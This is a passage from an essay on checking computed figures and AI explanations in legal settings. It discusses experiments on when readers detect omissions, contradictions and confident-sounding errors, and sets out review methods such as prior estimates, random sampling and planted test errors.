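The good results for plain steps and for coloured layouts may be compatible. Zhou's team kept the same steps and made it easier to see where each number came from, while a plan or template gives the reader something extra to check. If this difference explains the results, a court should ask for short steps with clear links to the sources.

### Omissions and a confident tone

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning that can't be checked by calculation. They showed each of 800 online workers one AI judgment about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable, based on a picture and a short text. Some judgments came with a sound explanation, and others with an explanation that had a planted error.

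When the explanation contradicted itself, 69.0 percent of readers reported an error, and 66.3 percent did when it included an invented detail. Only 39.4 percent did when the researchers had removed an important fact or step. Even in sound explanations, 15.5 percent reported an error. Omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning of the six AI models the researchers examined.

The calculations behind the wrong Form E totals and the expert's supplemental report in *Weber* were both missing the line a reader would need to find the mistake. A reader can check every line of such a calculation and still not find the error.

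Park's team also changed the tone of the explanations. When they used phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", the odds that a reader would report an error were about 40 percent lower than with neutral wording. Readers didn't say they trusted the confident version more, so asking reviewers whether the wording influenced them may not reveal much.

People who agreed with the AI's judgment tended to report fewer errors. They may have looked less carefully because they liked the conclusion, or accepted the conclusion because they had missed the errors. Either would be a reason for the party who loses from a figure to check it, as well as the party who gains.

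None of these researchers tested the length of the steps on its own. The closest evidence comes from the apartment experiments, in which some people saw a formula with eight inputs instead of two. In the first two experiments, the people who saw eight inputs made the worst price estimates of anyone who had a model. That suggests long calculations can be harder to use, but it doesn't show that people trust them more.

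### Making a review more likely to work

The participants in these experiments were students and online workers, not judges or lawyers. Some checked computed figures, but the figures were answers to school problems and estimates of apartment prices, not damages or prison sentences. Judges have more at stake than someone working for a 50-cent bonus, which should make them more careful, but they may also have less time to check each figure because they have many other files to read.

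Some experimental evidence supports the precaution of making an estimate before seeing the software's answer. In the third apartment experiment, people priced every apartment before they learned that there was a model. This time, those who later saw the formula corrected its mistakes about as well as those who didn't. However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not randomly assign people to estimate first or later, so another difference from the earlier experiments may explain the improvement. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people who had to think for themselves before getting help from an AI accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

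For the $80,000 invoice, a clerk could note that interest is $7,200 a year and the period is about two and a half years, so the answer should be near $18,000. That rough estimate would be enough to show that a total of $32,000 is wrong, but not to catch the $254.52 error that comes from dividing by 360. To find that, she would have to do the whole calculation by hand, as someone eventually did in Washington.

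While she is making the estimate, she can also list what the calculation ought to contain. Comparing the software's lines with her list would plausibly help her find omissions, but none of these experiments tested this.

The warning about unusual cases has better support, because the researchers randomly chose who saw it. A court has no software to give such a warning, but it can ask the parties what is unusual about the case. For example, before the expert presents a house valuation, the owner could list how the house differs from those used to fit the formula. No one has tested whether a list from an interested party works as well as a neutral warning.

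The results from the coloured layouts and the route drawn on the maze also give some support for putting each total beside its source. In the interest claim, this would mean showing the relevant part of the invoice next to the $80,000, and the contract clause next to the 9 percent. The experiments used short problems that fit on one screen, so the benefit for a 300-page bundle is a guess. The party who prepares the display also decides what to show, so the other side still needs the full documents.

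A checker with too little time to read everything can check a sample, if she chooses it herself and doesn't announce it in advance. These experiments did not test sampling, but its limits can be calculated. Suppose a payroll file has 2,000 shifts and 5 percent of them are wrong. A random sample of 60 shifts has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. If the checker recognizes only two thirds of the errors she looks at, as the students who read ordinary text did, her chance of finding at least one falls to about 87 percent.

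Checking a random sample of lines works much less well when each line depends on the one before. If one line in a chain of 100 is wrong, a sample of ten has a 10 percent chance of including it, and that error may make the total wrong. A reviewer should instead check every input and legal rule, then recompute the rest with other software.

An office that reviews many figures can measure how well its review works by planting errors. Suppose it adds 20 errors to copies of closed files, and its reviewers find 12 of them, or 60 percent. If they also found six real errors in similar files, those files probably contained about ten, so the reviewers missed about four. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. An office that planted only contradictions would probably overestimate the share of errors its reviewers find, because omissions are harder to notice.

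Planted errors can work for measuring reviewers' performance, as the researchers used them with their participants, but the studies don't show that reviewers become more careful when they know about the errors. The office should include plenty of correct files in the test, so that a reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything. It should also keep the altered copies well away from live cases, where a judge might rely on one.
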